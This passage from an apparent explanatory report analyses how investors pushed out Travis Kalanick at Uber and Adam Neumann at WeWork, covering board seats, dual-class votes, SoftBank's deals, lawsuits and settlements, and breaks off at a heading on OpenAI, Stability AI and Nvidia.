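| Kalanick | 3 | 3 |
| Benchmark | 1 | 1 |
| TPG | 1 | 1 |
| Expa-1 (Camp) | 1 | 1 |
| Whoever was chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Graves | 0 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund | 0 | 1 |
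| SoftBank | 0 | 2 |
| Independent directors, including the chair, whom the board approved | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 17 |

Kalanick and his Class B allies could choose seven of the eleven directors under the old rules, but Kalanick, Camp and Graves could choose only five of seventeen under the new ones. Kalanick would need twelve votes on a full board to become chief executive again, so he would have to win over seven directors whom the three had not chosen.

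Some early investors disliked losing their extra votes too. Pishevar threatened to sue to protect his, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### The purchase and the end of the lawsuit

None of the reforms would take effect unless SoftBank's purchase went through, and Kalanick and Benchmark delayed the purchase for weeks by fighting over the terms. They settled on November 12. Benchmark agreed to suspend its suit at once and to drop it when the deal closed. Kalanick agreed to get approval from a majority of the board before replacing a director in any of his three seats, according to Fortune's *Uber Board Strikes Agreement to Pave the Way for SoftBank Investment* (2017). That was less than the near-unanimous approval he had promised in June. Burns and Thain kept their seats.

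SoftBank and its partners then made a tender offer to Uber's shareholders at $32.97 a share. That price valued Uber at about $48 billion, 30% less than its last valuation of $68 billion. They also bought new shares from Uber at $48.77, the price investors had paid since late 2015, so Uber could keep its official valuation.

Shareholders sold 242.9 million shares for about $8 billion, and Uber sold new shares for $1.25 billion. The deal closed on January 18, 2018, and made SoftBank the largest shareholder, with about 15%. Kalanick sold nearly a third of his stake for about $1.4 billion, according to Fortune's *SoftBank is Now the Largest Stakeholder in Uber as Deal Closes* (2018). Two months earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that he planned to keep all his shares. He later offered half of them, but SoftBank limited how much it would buy from each seller. Benchmark sold about $900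 million of stock, according to Quartz.

A week later, Benchmark dropped the lawsuit "with prejudice," which means it can never sue Kalanick over the same matter again, according to Business Insider's *Benchmark has dropped its lawsuit against Travis Kalanick*. The only ruling in the case was about where to hear it, so no court decided whether Kalanick had committed fraud.

Rajeev Misra, the head of SoftBank's technology fund, wanted Uber to concentrate on the Americas, Europe and Australia rather than Asia, according to Fortune. Uber was losing a lot of money in Asia, but SoftBank also owned stakes in its main rivals there, including Grab in Southeast Asia. Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab in March 2018. Uber had its own reasons to leave, so the sale does not prove that SoftBank dictated the decision. SoftBank also had few votes on the board, because its two seats were still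 empty in May 2019 while they awaited approval from the US government committee that reviews foreign investments.

### Why the investment worked when the lawsuit had not

A court could cancel the board seats created by the 2016 vote, but Uber had to amend its charter to get rid of the ten-vote Class B shares. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would weaken its rights. Kalanick held about 35% of Class B, so he needed few allies to block the change. His opponents therefore had to give him or the other Class B holders a reason to agree.

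SoftBank's offer gave Benchmark and other early investors leverage. SoftBank wanted at least 14% of Uber and meant to buy most of that stake from existing shareholders, who had few other chances to sell while Uber was private. Benchmark and the other early investors said they would not sell unless Uber changed its governance and barred Kalanick from returning as chief executive, according to Benner and Isaac. SoftBank might not reach 14% without their shares, so anyone who wanted the deal had to take their demands seriously. SoftBank also reportedly insisted that Kalanick not return, according to Gizmodo.

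The directors then made the reforms depend on the purchase. This reassured Kalanick, who would give up his extra votes only if the deal closed. It also made the reforms hard to oppose, since a shareholder who wanted to sell had to accept them.

Kalanick wanted the deal too. SoftBank had threatened to put its money into Lyft, Uber's main US rival, which would have reduced the value of his 10% stake. According to Business Insider, one of his goals was to bring SoftBank into Uber and so keep it away from Lyft. The deal also ended the lawsuit and let him keep his three seats, and his opponents dropped their demand for an outright ban on his return.

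The lawsuit probably helped Benchmark even though Benchmark never won a ruling. Kalanick wanted the suit to end, and only Benchmark could end it, so in November Benchmark could offer to drop it as part of a deal. But without SoftBank's offer, it is hard to see why Kalanick would have given up his votes.

The pressure on Kalanick came from other shareholders who wanted to sell, not from a shortage of cash at Uber. The company had lost more than $3 billion in the previous year but still had billions in the bank, and about 86% of SoftBank's money went to selling shareholders rather than to Uber. Investors in a public company can sell on the stock market at any time, so a founder there is much less exposed to this kind of pressure.

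### Kalanick leaves the board

Kalanick kept the right to name three directors for another 16 months, until the voting agreement expired with Uber's IPO in May 2019. Uber went public with a single class of shares, unlike many startups of the time. Quartz's *Uber is bucking the biggest trend in startup IPOs this decade* traced that choice to the SoftBank deal. Kalanick was then the third-largest shareholder, with 8.6%, behind SoftBank and Benchmark, according to Fortune (2019).

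Insiders usually have to wait some months after an IPO before they can sell their shares. Kalanick's wait ended on November 6, 2019, and within weeks he sold all his remaining shares for almost $3 billion, according to Transport Topics' *Uber’s Travis Kalanick to Leave Board to Focus on New Business*. He left the board at the end of December, two and a half years after he resigned as chief executive.

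## WeWork, August and September 2019: the failed share sale

Adam Neumann had a stronger legal position at WeWork than Travis Kalanick had at Uber. Kalanick held about 16% of the votes and depended on board seats and allies. Neumann controlled more than half of the votes, so he could win an ordinary shareholder vote alone and replace directors who turned against him. He still resigned as chief executive on September 24, 2019, six weeks after WeWork published its plan to sell shares to the public.

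### What Neumann controlled

WeWork takes long leases on office space and rents out desks and rooms on shorter terms. Its parent, which had renamed itself the We Company that year, published its S-1 on August 14. The public would buy Class A shares, with one vote each, and Class B and Class C shares would carry 20 each. According to Business Insider, Neumann could vote about 2.4 million Class A shares, 112.5 million Class B shares and 1 million Class C shares. He did not own all of them. The company's directors and senior executives as a group owned the Class C shares, for example, but only he could vote them.

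The We Company warned buyers in the S-1 that Neumann would control more than 50% of the votes after the IPO. That would let him elect and remove directors and, through them, appoint and remove officers. He could also decide on mergers, dividends and new share issues. Under stock exchange rules the company would be a "controlled company," which does not need fully independent committees to set pay and choose directors.

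The S-1 put few limits on this power. Holders of high-vote shares would keep control until the high-vote shares held by Neumann and certain recipients of his shares fell below 5% of all shares. That limit would barely have constrained him, because a founder with 20 votes a share loses the majority at about 4.8%. When he died, the shares would pass to people he had chosen, who in some cases would keep the 20 votes a share. Neumann and his wife, Rebekah, had also pledged to give $1 billion to charity within ten years of the IPO. If they fell short, the We Company would cut all high-vote shares to ten votes each.

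The clause on Neumann's successor drew the most ridicule. If he died or became permanently incapacitated within ten years of the IPO, a special committee would choose the next chief executive. Its members would be Rebekah Neumann, who was not a director, and two directors, Bruce Dunlevie of Benchmark and Steven Langman, according to IR Impact's *Attorney says 'unusual' WeWork CEO succession plan illustrates trend* (2019). If both men had left the board, she would pick one or two other directors to join her. Charles Elson, the University of Delaware governance expert who had also criticized Uber's reform plan, thought an independent person should run the succession. But he said it didn't "really matter" because the family would stay in control regardless, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Founder's grip on WeWork may be hard for investors to stomach*.

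### Neumann's dealings with the company

Neumann also owned stakes in four buildings where WeWork rented space, and in three cases WeWork had signed the lease on the day he acquired his stake. In the first half of 2019 it paid $4.2 million to the entities that owned the buildings. The We Company said any further large deal with an insider would need the consent of the whole audit committee or a majority of the board. Neumann could replace the members of both, so neither was much of a check on him.

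The S-1 also shows that in 2019 the company issued $5.9 million of partnership interests to a firm Neumann controlled, in return for the rights to the word "we." In a separate transaction, it granted him options on 42.5 million shares, then accepted his $362.1 million promissory note as payment when he exercised 9.4 million of them. He repaid the note in August by handing back the shares, and the company gave him the same number of "profits interests," a type of award that pays out only if the company's value rises. He had carried little risk, because if the shares fell in value he could return them instead of paying cash.

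The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews S-1s, questioned several of these points in a letter to Neumann on August 30. Its staff asked for a chart of all his transactions with the company. They also objected to the statement that he had sold no shares since October 2017, because he had turned his shares into cash by borrowing against them. WeWork revised that statement but refused to add the chart, which it said would not help investors. The letter is published with the replies from WeWork's law firm, Skadden (2019).

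### Losses, and a loan that depended on the sale

WeWork's revenue doubled in 2018 to $1.8 billion, but the company had never made a profit. *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann to Get Its IPO Back on Track* (Turner and Tan, 2019) reported that it lost $2.9 billion in three years and another $690 million in the first half of 2019. Axios' *WeWork files for long-awaited IPO* (2019) gave the half-year loss as $904 million, probably because that figure included losses that fell on outside partners in WeWork's subsidiaries. The company had $2.47 billion in cash and had committed to $33.9 billion in lease payments it could not cancel.

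WeWork planned to fund itself with its IPO and a loan that depended on the IPO. On August 13, a group of banks including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed to lend up to $6 billion.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of credit, which guarantee payments to landlords and others | $2.0 billion | Closing of the IPO |
| Term loan, first part | $1.0 billion | Closing of the IPO |
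| Term loan, second part | $1.5 billion | Accounts for the second quarter of 2020 |
| Term loan, third part | $1.5 billion | Accounts for the whole of 2020 |

The banks had agreed to lend only if the IPO raised at least $3 billion (BNN Bloomberg, *WeWork submits IPO plan showing US$690M loss in first half*) and took place by December 31 (Fin24, *WeWork plows ahead with listing, reshapes board to counter skepticism*). SEC staff asked WeWork to highlight the $3 billion condition. Instead, WeWork deleted the short summary of the loan near the front of the S-1 and left only the longer description on page 87.

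A successful IPO would have brought in much less than $9 billion at first. WeWork would have received $3 billion from the sale and could have borrowed $1 billion in cash, plus the letters of credit. The terms of its existing bonds would have kept it from drawing the rest of the term loan unless it refinanced those bonds. Even so, investors deciding whether to buy shares were in effect also deciding whether WeWork got its loan.

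The $3 billion condition became harder to meet as WeWork's value fell, because the company would have had to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same sum. If WeWork had been valued at $47 billion before the sale, new shareholders would have owned 6% of it afterward. At $15 billion they would have owned 17%, and at $10 billion, 23%.

### From $47 billion to $10 billion

SoftBank, WeWork's largest investor, put in new money in January 2019 at a valuation of $47 billion. WeWork had already sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1. In July it aimed to raise about $3.5 billion in September, which would have been the year's second-largest IPO after Uber's. On September 4, its lawyers told the SEC that WeWork had discussed a price range with its banks in late August and expected to finish the sale in September.

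Buyers were much less keen. On September 12, Renaissance Capital's *WeWork's anti-dilution provisions could grant $400 million to SoftBank and others* (2019) cited rumors of a valuation as low as $10 billion. Turner and Tan reported the next day that the IPO might value WeWork at as little as $15 billion, and that its lead advisers, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, had concerns about going ahead.

SoftBank wanted WeWork to withdraw the IPO, but the company pressed on, according to The Real Deal's *WeWork pushes ahead with September IPO* (2019). SoftBank stood to lose a lot from a low price. At a $15 billion valuation, each $1 billion it had invested in January would have been worth about $320 million. Holders of WeWork's senior preferred stock, including SoftBank, were entitled to free shares if the IPO price was below what they had paid, but Renaissance Capital valued these at only a little over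 $400 million in total. Neumann needed the IPO to get the bank loan. He and his main backer disagreed about the IPO before there was any public sign that directors wanted him to resign.

### What Neumann gave up, step by step

Neumann made his first concession by September 3, when WeWork told the SEC that it had unwound the $5.9 million trademark deal. The company had also added a woman to its board. On September 13 it amended the S-1 again, and City AM's *Wework IPO* quoted it as saying the changes were "in response to market feedback." Neumann made larger concessions when he resigned eleven days later.

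| Subject | S-1 of August 14 | Amendment of September 13 | Agreement of September 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on each of his high-vote shares | 20 | 10 | 3, after an IPO |
| Who would choose his successor | A committee that included his wife, if he died or became incapacitated | The board | Unchanged |
| His wife's role | Senior executive | No family member may join the board | Leaves the company |
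| Profits from his property deals with WeWork | Kept by Neumann | Paid to the company | Unchanged |
| His own job | Chief executive | Chief executive | Non-executive chairman |

The September 13 amendment also barred Neumann from selling more than 10% of his shares a year in the second and third years after the IPO. His high-vote shares would fall to one vote each if he died or became incapacitated (Axios, *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO*, 2019), so he could no longer pass control to his heirs.

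WeWork also wrote that the board "has the ability to remove our chief executive officer," which CNN (2019) quoted as part of the new arrangements for succession. This added little, because the amendment left Neumann's power over the board unchanged. A University of Delaware governance expert told Fortune (2019) that the board could certainly have voted to fire him, but that he could then have replaced the board.

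Still, outside investors' reluctance to buy shares had made Neumann reverse several decisions, even though he was chief executive with a majority of the votes and they had no legal right to object. All of these decisions concerned his or his family's power and money. WeWork did not promise to open fewer offices or sign fewer leases, although its losses also worried buyers. Axios thought many investors found Neumann more controversial than the business model, which may explain why the company offered changes to his position first.

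### The resignation

Despite the amendment, the sale slipped from September to October. *WeWork CEO Adam Neumann Stepping Down* (Davis, 2019) reports that in the days before September 24, board members pressed Neumann to step aside and become non-executive chairman, hoping to rescue the IPO. They were mainly concerned about his apparent conflicts of interest and how quickly he spent money. Davis relied on anonymous people briefed on the talks and names none of the directors. The evidence here is therefore weaker than for Uber, where the investors' letter and the court filings became public.

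Neumann agreed that day. He said in a statement that scrutiny of him had become "a significant distraction" and that leaving was in the company's best interest. Two senior executives, Artie Minson and Sebastian Gunningham, took over as joint chief executives and said they would look for the best time for an IPO. His departure did not immediately reassure WeWork's lenders, and the company's bonds at first fell to 92.75 cents on the dollar, their lowest price in more than four months.

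### How many votes he would have kept

Neumann could keep his majority of the votes after the first cut, from 20 votes a share to ten, but the second, to three, would have ended it once WeWork sold shares. If all other shares have one vote, a founder needs about 5% of the shares to keep a majority at 20 votes a share, 9% at ten and 25% at three.

Neumann's exact stake is uncertain because WeWork left the figures blank in the S-1 until it could set the size of the sale. In *WeWork's Loaners Are Starting to Sweat*, published that October, Ali (2019) valued the stake at $3 billion when the company was worth $10 billion, which implies about 30% of the shares. Ali also valued it at around $20 billion at WeWork's peak, or 43% of $47 billion. That is too high, because SoftBank, Benchmark and JPMorgan held about 165 million shares between them, according to Fortune's *What WeWork's IPO Prospectus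 Tells Us About Its Business* (2019). Neumann voted about 116 million, so he can't have had more than about 41%, even if nobody else owned any shares.

If his 116 million shares were 30% of the company, other people owned about 270 million. An IPO that raised $3 billion at a $10 billion valuation would have added about 116 million more shares, each with one vote. The table shows what his position would have been after such a sale.

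| Votes per high-vote share | Neumann's votes | Everyone else's votes | Neumann's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,272 million | 386 million | 85% |
| 10 | 1,137 million | 386 million | 75% |
| 3 | 343 million | 386 million | 47% |

Cutting Adam Neumann's high-vote shares from 20 votes each to ten would have left him with about three-quarters of the votes. The Business Journal's *WeWork to list shares on Nasdaq, reduce CEO's voting power* (2019), an Associated Press report, said he would keep a majority. At three votes a share, he would have fallen just short of a majority. These estimates count everyone else's shares as having one vote each, but some other insiders also had high-vote shares, so his true figures were probably lower. SoftBank was also due to receive more shares under a warrant in April 2020, which would have reduced his voting power further.

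With three votes per share, Neumann's share of the vote depends on the sale. At a $15 billion valuation, WeWork would have issued fewer new shares, and he would have had just under 50% of the votes. Without any IPO, he would have had about 56%. Davis reported that the three-vote rule would apply after an IPO. If that is right, Neumann still held a majority of the votes on the day he resigned.

### Why he agreed

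Neumann's votes gave him control of WeWork's decisions, so he could have responded to the directors by replacing them with a board that would keep him as chief executive. But WeWork's immediate problem was that too few outsiders wanted to buy its shares. The company would have had to explain the purge to the same investors whose doubts about his power were holding up the IPO, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs already had doubts about selling the shares.

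Delaying the IPO put the $6 billion loan at risk. On September 24, WeWork could still borrow the money, but only if it completed an IPO of at least $3 billion in the next 14 weeks. Otherwise, Davis wrote, the company would have to find another source of capital in 2020.

It is harder to say how soon WeWork would run out of cash. At the rate of its losses in the first half of 2019, $2.47 billion would have lasted between 16 and 21 months. But WeWork paid to fit out new offices at the start and spread that cost over several years in its accounts, so it was using up cash faster than it was recording losses. In October SoftBank agreed to provide $5 billion in new financing. SoftBank, WeWork's largest investor, was the obvious source of a rescue, and a founder who expects to need one within weeks is in a weak position to fight the investor likely to provide it.

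Uber had billions in the bank in 2017, so its investors relied mainly on the threat of a damaging public fight. WeWork's investors did not need to threaten anything, because the company could not carry on as planned without new money and they could decline to provide it.

Neumann also had personal reasons to want a successful IPO. He had a $500 million credit line secured on his Class B shares, and the lenders could seize and sell the shares if he defaulted, according to Mashayekhi (2019) in *Reading WeWork's S-1 Is Like Staring Into Adam Neumann's Soul*. Such a sale would also have cut his votes, because Class B shares generally became one-vote shares when sold. By August he had drawn between $380 million and $389 million of the credit line.

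The lenders were JPMorgan, UBS and Credit Suisse. Euromoney's *WeWork* reported that JPMorgan had lent Neumann a further $97.5 million. JPMorgan was also leading the IPO, owned WeWork shares and had joined the group behind the $6 billion loan, so falling out with it would have been very risky for him. But no public evidence shows that JPMorgan used its loans to push him out.

The size of Neumann's personal debt was probably not decisive. Even at a $10 billion valuation, the $380 million he owed was about 13% of the $3 billion that Ali thought Neumann's stake was worth, although Neumann had pledged only some of his shares. But he could not easily sell private shares to repay the debt. By early October, with the IPO off, the banks wanted new terms that required him to pledge other assets too.

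Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that Neumann had also already raised more than $700 million by selling shares and borrowing against them. Unlike Kalanick in 2017, he would therefore have stayed rich even if his company failed, which should have made him more willing to resist his investors.

But the rest of his fortune was in WeWork. On the 30% estimate, each extra $1 billion in the company's value was worth about $300 million to him and the people whose shares he voted. He would have gained from resigning if it made the IPO possible or even raised the price a little.

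Neumann's unvested awards gave him less reason to stay than they first appear to. He risked losing them if he resigned, because they vested only while he was chief executive. But 56% of the 42.5 million awards would pay out only if the stock market valued WeWork at $50 billion or more, and some of those only at $90 billion. Buyers were talking about $10 billion or $15 billion, so he was unlikely to collect that 56% soon.

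The terms of Neumann's exit made it easier to accept. He became non-executive chairman, kept his shares and gave up his 20 votes a share, which he was unlikely to get through an IPO anyway. If the sale went ahead under the new chief executives, his stake would have a market price again, and even at three votes a share he would hold close to a majority of the votes.

### Neumann's account and the directors'

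In his statement, Neumann said the business had "never been stronger" but that scrutiny of him was getting in the way. The directors who pressed him thought his conflicts of interest and spending justified the scrutiny. The Delaware expert told Fortune that the affair was "more of an indictment against the dual-class structures" than against Neumann.

Seven years later, Neumann blamed himself. *Adam Neumann says a car ride with Masayoshi Son is when WeWork's...* (Arshad, 2026) recounts a podcast interview in which he traced the failure to a meeting in late 2016 with Son, SoftBank's founder. The night before, he said, WeWork's board had agreed that he would raise $300 million to $400 million, slow the company's growth, make a profit and go public. Son offered him more than $4 billion during a car ride, and both men signed the terms on an iPad. By the time he walked back to the office, Neumann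 said, "I forgot what we were all about." He also admitted that WeWork had made long commitments to landlords while its customers made only short ones.

This account fits the S-1 better than Neumann's 2019 statement does, since the losses and lease commitments were large whoever ran the company. It also shifts part of the responsibility to SoftBank, which funded the growth that buyers later balked at. Neumann had an interest in telling it that way, because he was promoting a new property company, Flow, and investors are more likely to back a founder who has learned from his mistakes. His story is about how WeWork got into trouble, and in Arshad's report he says little about the days in September when the directors asked him to go.

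If his memory of 2016 is accurate, the board had a plan for slower growth and dropped it once one investor offered ten times as much money. WeWork had already signed the leases by the time the directors turned against him in 2019.

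## WeWork after October 2019: the rescue money, Neumann's payout and the lawsuits

When Adam Neumann resigned as chief executive on September 24, 2019, he stayed on as WeWork's chairman and probably still held a majority of the votes. WeWork still needed the money it had hoped to raise through its IPO. SoftBank offered a rescue in October, and Neumann agreed to give up the chair and his votes. In return he was to get about $1.6 billion in share sales, credit and cash. SoftBank later refused to buy the shares, and agreed to buy about half of them only after 16 months and two lawsuits.

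### The rescue package

Fortune (2020) reported that by October 2019 WeWork was weeks away from running out of money. SoftBank proposed a rescue on October 11. The next day WeWork's board formed a special committee of two directors, Bruce Dunlevie of Benchmark and Lewis Frankfort, to weigh the offer against a loan package that JPMorgan was arranging. SoftBank and its $100 billion Vision Fund then owned 27.1% of WeWork and had named two of the company's directors. The judge in the later lawsuit took this account mainly from the committee's own complaint (Bouchard 2020, *In re WeWork Litigation*).

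WeWork, SoftBank, the Vision Fund and Neumann signed the agreement on October 22. WeWork and SoftBank announced these terms:

| Part of the package | Amount | Who would get it |
|---|---|---|
| New shares at $11.60 each, which SoftBank already had to pay for in April 2020 | $1.5 billion | WeWork |
| Secured notes (loans backed by WeWork's assets) | $1.1 billion | WeWork |
| Unsecured notes | $2.2 billion | WeWork |
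| Letters of credit | $1.75 billion | WeWork, as guarantees rather than cash |
| Tender offer at $19.19 a share | Up to $3.0 billion | Existing shareholders other than SoftBank |

SoftBank's rescue package totaled $9.55 billion, but WeWork would receive at most $4.8 billion of it in cash. SoftBank had already promised $1.5 billion of that cash, so the new money came to $3.3 billion, only slightly more than SoftBank offered to pay the other shareholders.

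The companies did not announce a valuation. If WeWork had about 390 million shares, as the estimates of Neumann's stake suggest, it was worth about $7.5 billion at the tender price, 84% less than its January valuation. SoftBank was offering shareholders 65% more per share than it was paying WeWork.

SoftBank expected to own about 80% of WeWork's shares but said it would not control the company, because it would not have a majority of the votes among either the shareholders or the directors. WeWork would therefore be an "associate" of SoftBank rather than a subsidiary, which probably kept WeWork's debts and lease commitments out of SoftBank's consolidated accounts. But when WeWork's directors set up the special committee, they wrote that the full deal, as originally proposed, would give SoftBank "majority economic ownership and voting control."

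### What Neumann received and gave up

The joint announcement did not mention any payment to Neumann. According to Fortune, he could sell up to $970 million of shares in the tender offer, about a third of the total. SoftBank also lent him $430 million, slightly more than he had drawn on his bank credit line by August, so the loan probably replaced that debt. Verdict, a business news site, put the whole package at $1.6 billion. The share sale and the loan account for $1.4 billion of it. The rest was probably the $200 million cash payout that Verdict found in later filings, part of which was a fee for not competing with WeWork.

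In the share sale, Neumann would have received the same price as any other shareholder who sold, so only the loan and the cash were specific to him.

In return, Neumann gave up the chair to Marcelo Claure, SoftBank's chief operating officer, and became a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote. He also signed a proxy that let the board vote his high-vote shares. SoftBank could not have ended his control just by buying more stock, because those shares would have carried about 62% of the votes even after its $1.5 billion purchase. They made up 14.1% of the company, counting every share that WeWork had promised to issue, and had ten votes each, while every other share had one.

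The $1.5 billion investment and the board changes also needed the approval of WeWork's shareholders, which Neumann could probably have refused on his own. The changes took effect around October 30, when SoftBank paid the money. WeWork then had a ten-seat board:

| Who chose the director | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank or the Vision Fund | 5 | Marcelo Claure, Ron Fisher, Steven Langman; two not yet named |
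| Benchmark | 1 | Bruce Dunlevie |
| Hony Capital, another investor | 1 | John Zhao |
| Nobody connected with WeWork | 2 | Jeff Sine, Mark Schwartz |
| The special committee | 1 | Lewis Frankfort |

Two months earlier, WeWork had named Langman to the committee that, together with Neumann's wife, would have chosen Neumann's successor. Langman now held one of SoftBank's seats.

Neumann gave up his votes before SoftBank had bought any of his shares, so he had no protection if SoftBank changed its mind. Travis Kalanick had that protection at Uber because he lost his extra votes only when SoftBank's purchase closed.

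### SoftBank withdraws the offer

SoftBank opened the tender offer in November 2019 but did not have to complete it unless several conditions were met. One concerned ChinaCo, which ran WeWork's business in China. WeWork was to buy the Vision Fund's stake in ChinaCo with WeWork shares. ChinaCo's smaller investors had to either join in or waive their rights to buy the stake first and to sell alongside the Vision Fund. All parties had promised to use "reasonable best efforts" to complete the deal.

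The special committee later alleged that Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, regretted the investment by November and that SoftBank tried to make the ChinaCo condition fail. According to the committee's complaint, SoftBank negotiated to have Trustbridge, one of ChinaCo's investors, take 51% of the business instead, and pressed other investors not to waive their rights. As a workaround, the committee proposed in early 2020 that the Vision Fund keep its ChinaCo stake and still receive the WeWork shares, about 8% of the company. The Vision Fund called this acceptable, but the proposal was eventually rejected.

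On March 17, 2020, as the pandemic was emptying offices, SoftBank listed four conditions of its tender offer that it said had not been met. It ended the offer on April 1. The committee sued in WeWork's name on April 7, and Neumann filed his own suit on May 4. In a statement on Business Wire, the committee said SoftBank had already received most of its benefits under the agreement, including "broad control of WeWork," while minority shareholders had not been able to sell. SoftBank was also withholding a $1.1 billion loan to WeWork, in the form of secured notes, which depended on the tender offer. It offered WeWork the loan in June.

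### Who could sue for WeWork

SoftBank first responded by questioning whether the committee could sue. In a letter to the board on April 17, it argued that Dunlevie and Frankfort had a conflict of interest because they wanted to sell their own shares in the tender offer. The two men replied that every other director had a conflict too. SoftBank had chosen four of the eight directors at the time, including Sandeep Mathrani, whom it had also picked as chief executive.

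On April 29 the board voted six to two, with Dunlevie and Frankfort opposed, to look for two temporary directors who would decide whether the committee had the authority to sue. A month later it appointed Alex Dimitrief and Fred Arnold, paying each $250,000 for two months. They concluded in July that the committee did not have that authority, and WeWork asked the court for permission to drop its own lawsuit.

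To oppose this, the committee wanted to see the legal advice that WeWork's managers had received about appointing the two men, but the managers refused. In August, Bouchard ruled that managers cannot on their own keep a company's legal advice from one of its directors, a question no Delaware court had settled before. Another ruling in the case, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re WeWork Litigation*, describes how WeWork's chief legal officer and its law firm, Skadden, had encouraged the committee to sue and commented on drafts of the complaint. SoftBank's executives and lawyers protested to WeWork soon after the committee filed it.

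On December 14, 2020, Bouchard refused to let WeWork drop the case. He also rejected SoftBank's argument that WeWork could not sue because only the selling shareholders had lost anything. He wrote that WeWork could enforce the contract because it had signed it, and that it stood to gain from having SoftBank "deeply committed" to its success. The contract gave ordinary shareholders no right to enforce the promise of best efforts, so most of them could not have relied on that promise without WeWork's suit. He dismissed a separate claim that SoftBank had breached its fiduciary duties but let the whole contract claim continue.

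These rulings mattered to small shareholders. If the temporary directors' conclusion had stood, WeWork, whose chief executive SoftBank had chosen, could have ended its suit against SoftBank. Neumann would still have had his own case because he had signed the contract himself.

### The 2021 settlement

The parties settled on February 25, 2021, shortly before a trial. SoftBank (2021) called the terms confidential. Two days later it told investors in its *Settlement Agreement with Adam Neumann and WeWork Special Committee* (2021) that it would pay about $1.6 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. The other terms come from the press, mainly The Real Deal (2021) and a Wall Street Journal report summarized by S&P Global (2021).

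| | Agreement of October 2019 | Settlement of February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares SoftBank would buy | Up to $3.0 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Neumann's part of that | Up to $970 million | $480 million to $500 million |
| Everyone else's part | About $2.0 billion | About $1.0 billion |
| Neumann's loan from SoftBank | $430 million | Extended by five years |
| Cash for Neumann, apart from share sales | Probably about $200 million, including a non-compete fee | $50 million for legal fees and $50 million of the promised non-compete fee |

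The reported $1.5 billion for shares and $100 million for Neumann fit SoftBank's own figures, since they add up to $1.6 billion. Verdict later reported, based on filings, that the cash was slightly more than $105 million. SoftBank bought about half the shares it had first agreed to buy, according to Reuters' *SoftBank reaches settlement with former WeWork CEO Neumann*, so the price per share probably stayed close to $19.19.

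Neumann and the other sellers took the same cut of about 50% on their shares, but only Neumann is reported to have received extra cash and more time to repay a loan. The settlement also lowered the valuation WeWork had to exceed for his profits interests to pay out. He had to stay away from the board for a year.

In all, Neumann probably received between $680 million and $780 million in cash, depending on whether the $200 million Verdict reported includes the settlement money. He still owed SoftBank the $430 million.

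### Employees and small shareholders

Employees had also hoped to sell shares in the tender offer. Thousands lost their jobs in the months after the rescue, and Fortune reported that many were angry about Neumann's exit terms. Even the two temporary directors, who opposed the lawsuit, accepted that completing the offer would have helped morale by letting staff sell at an attractive price.

The shares that SoftBank did not buy were worth much less by the time WeWork went public in October 2021. Each old share became about 0.83 of a new one, priced at $10, so it was worth $8.26. At that value, halving the offer cost shareholders other than Neumann nearly $600 million. They also had to wait until 2021 for the money they received, whereas Neumann had SoftBank's loan from the start.

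### The listing and the bankruptcy

In March 2021 WeWork took an easier route to the stock market than a second IPO, agreeing to merge with BowX Acquisition, a blank-check company (a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business). Turner (2021) reported in *WeWork agrees to $9 billion SPAC deal in new path to go public* that the deal valued WeWork at $9 billion, including its debt. The shares began trading on October 21, 2021.

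The merger brought in about $1.3 billion. According to WeWork (2021), companies linked to SoftBank then owned about 56% of the shares, and Neumann had 10.9% of the votes. He could vote his own shares again, but they now carried one vote each.

WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023 with nearly $19 billion of debt, Arshad reported. Lenders are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so the remaining employees and small investors had little hope of recovering anything. Neumann tried to buy the company in early 2024, reportedly with more than $500 million of financing.

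### What the removal achieved

Neumann's departure made the rescue easier, but WeWork still had to pay for the leases it had signed under him. SoftBank had put $6 billion into WeWork before October 2019, according to SoftBank's law firm, Morrison & Foerster (2019). It spent another $1.5 billion on new shares and $1.5 billion under the settlement, bringing its total spending on stock to about $9 billion. At the 2021 listing price, SoftBank's shares and warrants were worth about $4.5 billion.

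Removing Neumann ended the dealings between him and WeWork that had worried investors, and it gave the company a board that he could not replace. WeWork survived another four years, long enough to go public and to pay landlords and staff who might have lost out in 2019. It is hard to say how much of its later failure was due to leases signed under Neumann and how much to the pandemic, which arrived within six months of his exit. Removing him in 2017 or 2018, before WeWork signed many of those leases, might have made more difference. But SoftBank was then financing the growth, and Neumann could have replaced any directors who objected.

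### Bought out or beaten

Neumann's payout only partly supports the common view that investors can't beat a founder who controls the votes and have to buy him out. Neumann resigned as chief executive four weeks before the rescue agreement, with no known payment attached to that decision. The failed IPO had already forced him to give up that job and to accept fewer votes per share after a listing. In October, SoftBank paid for his position as chair and his remaining votes. Kalanick also resigned first and sold shares only months later, in the deal that ended his extra votes.

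The amount Neumann received also fell once he had no votes left to offer. SoftBank bought only half of the shares it had agreed to buy from him, and he got that money because he had a contract he could enforce in court.

The payout was arguably the cheapest way to save what remained of WeWork. The $200 million in cash was about 2% of the rescue package and 3% of what SoftBank had already invested. WeWork had only weeks of cash left, so a long fight with Neumann over the shareholder vote could have bankrupted it. JPMorgan's rival loan also gave him another option, at least in principle, which raised the price of his consent.

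But Neumann also had a lot to lose from a fight. The 116 million shares he voted were worth about $2.2 billion at the tender price, and he had borrowed heavily against some of them. A bankruptcy would have wiped out most of that value and left him with the debt. SoftBank might therefore have got his votes in exchange for the share purchase and the loan, without the extra cash. If the committee was right that Son regretted the deal within weeks, SoftBank may have come to think it had overpaid, though probably more for WeWork than for Neumann's votes.

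## OpenAI, Stability AI and Nvidia: outside pressure to remove or restore a chief executive

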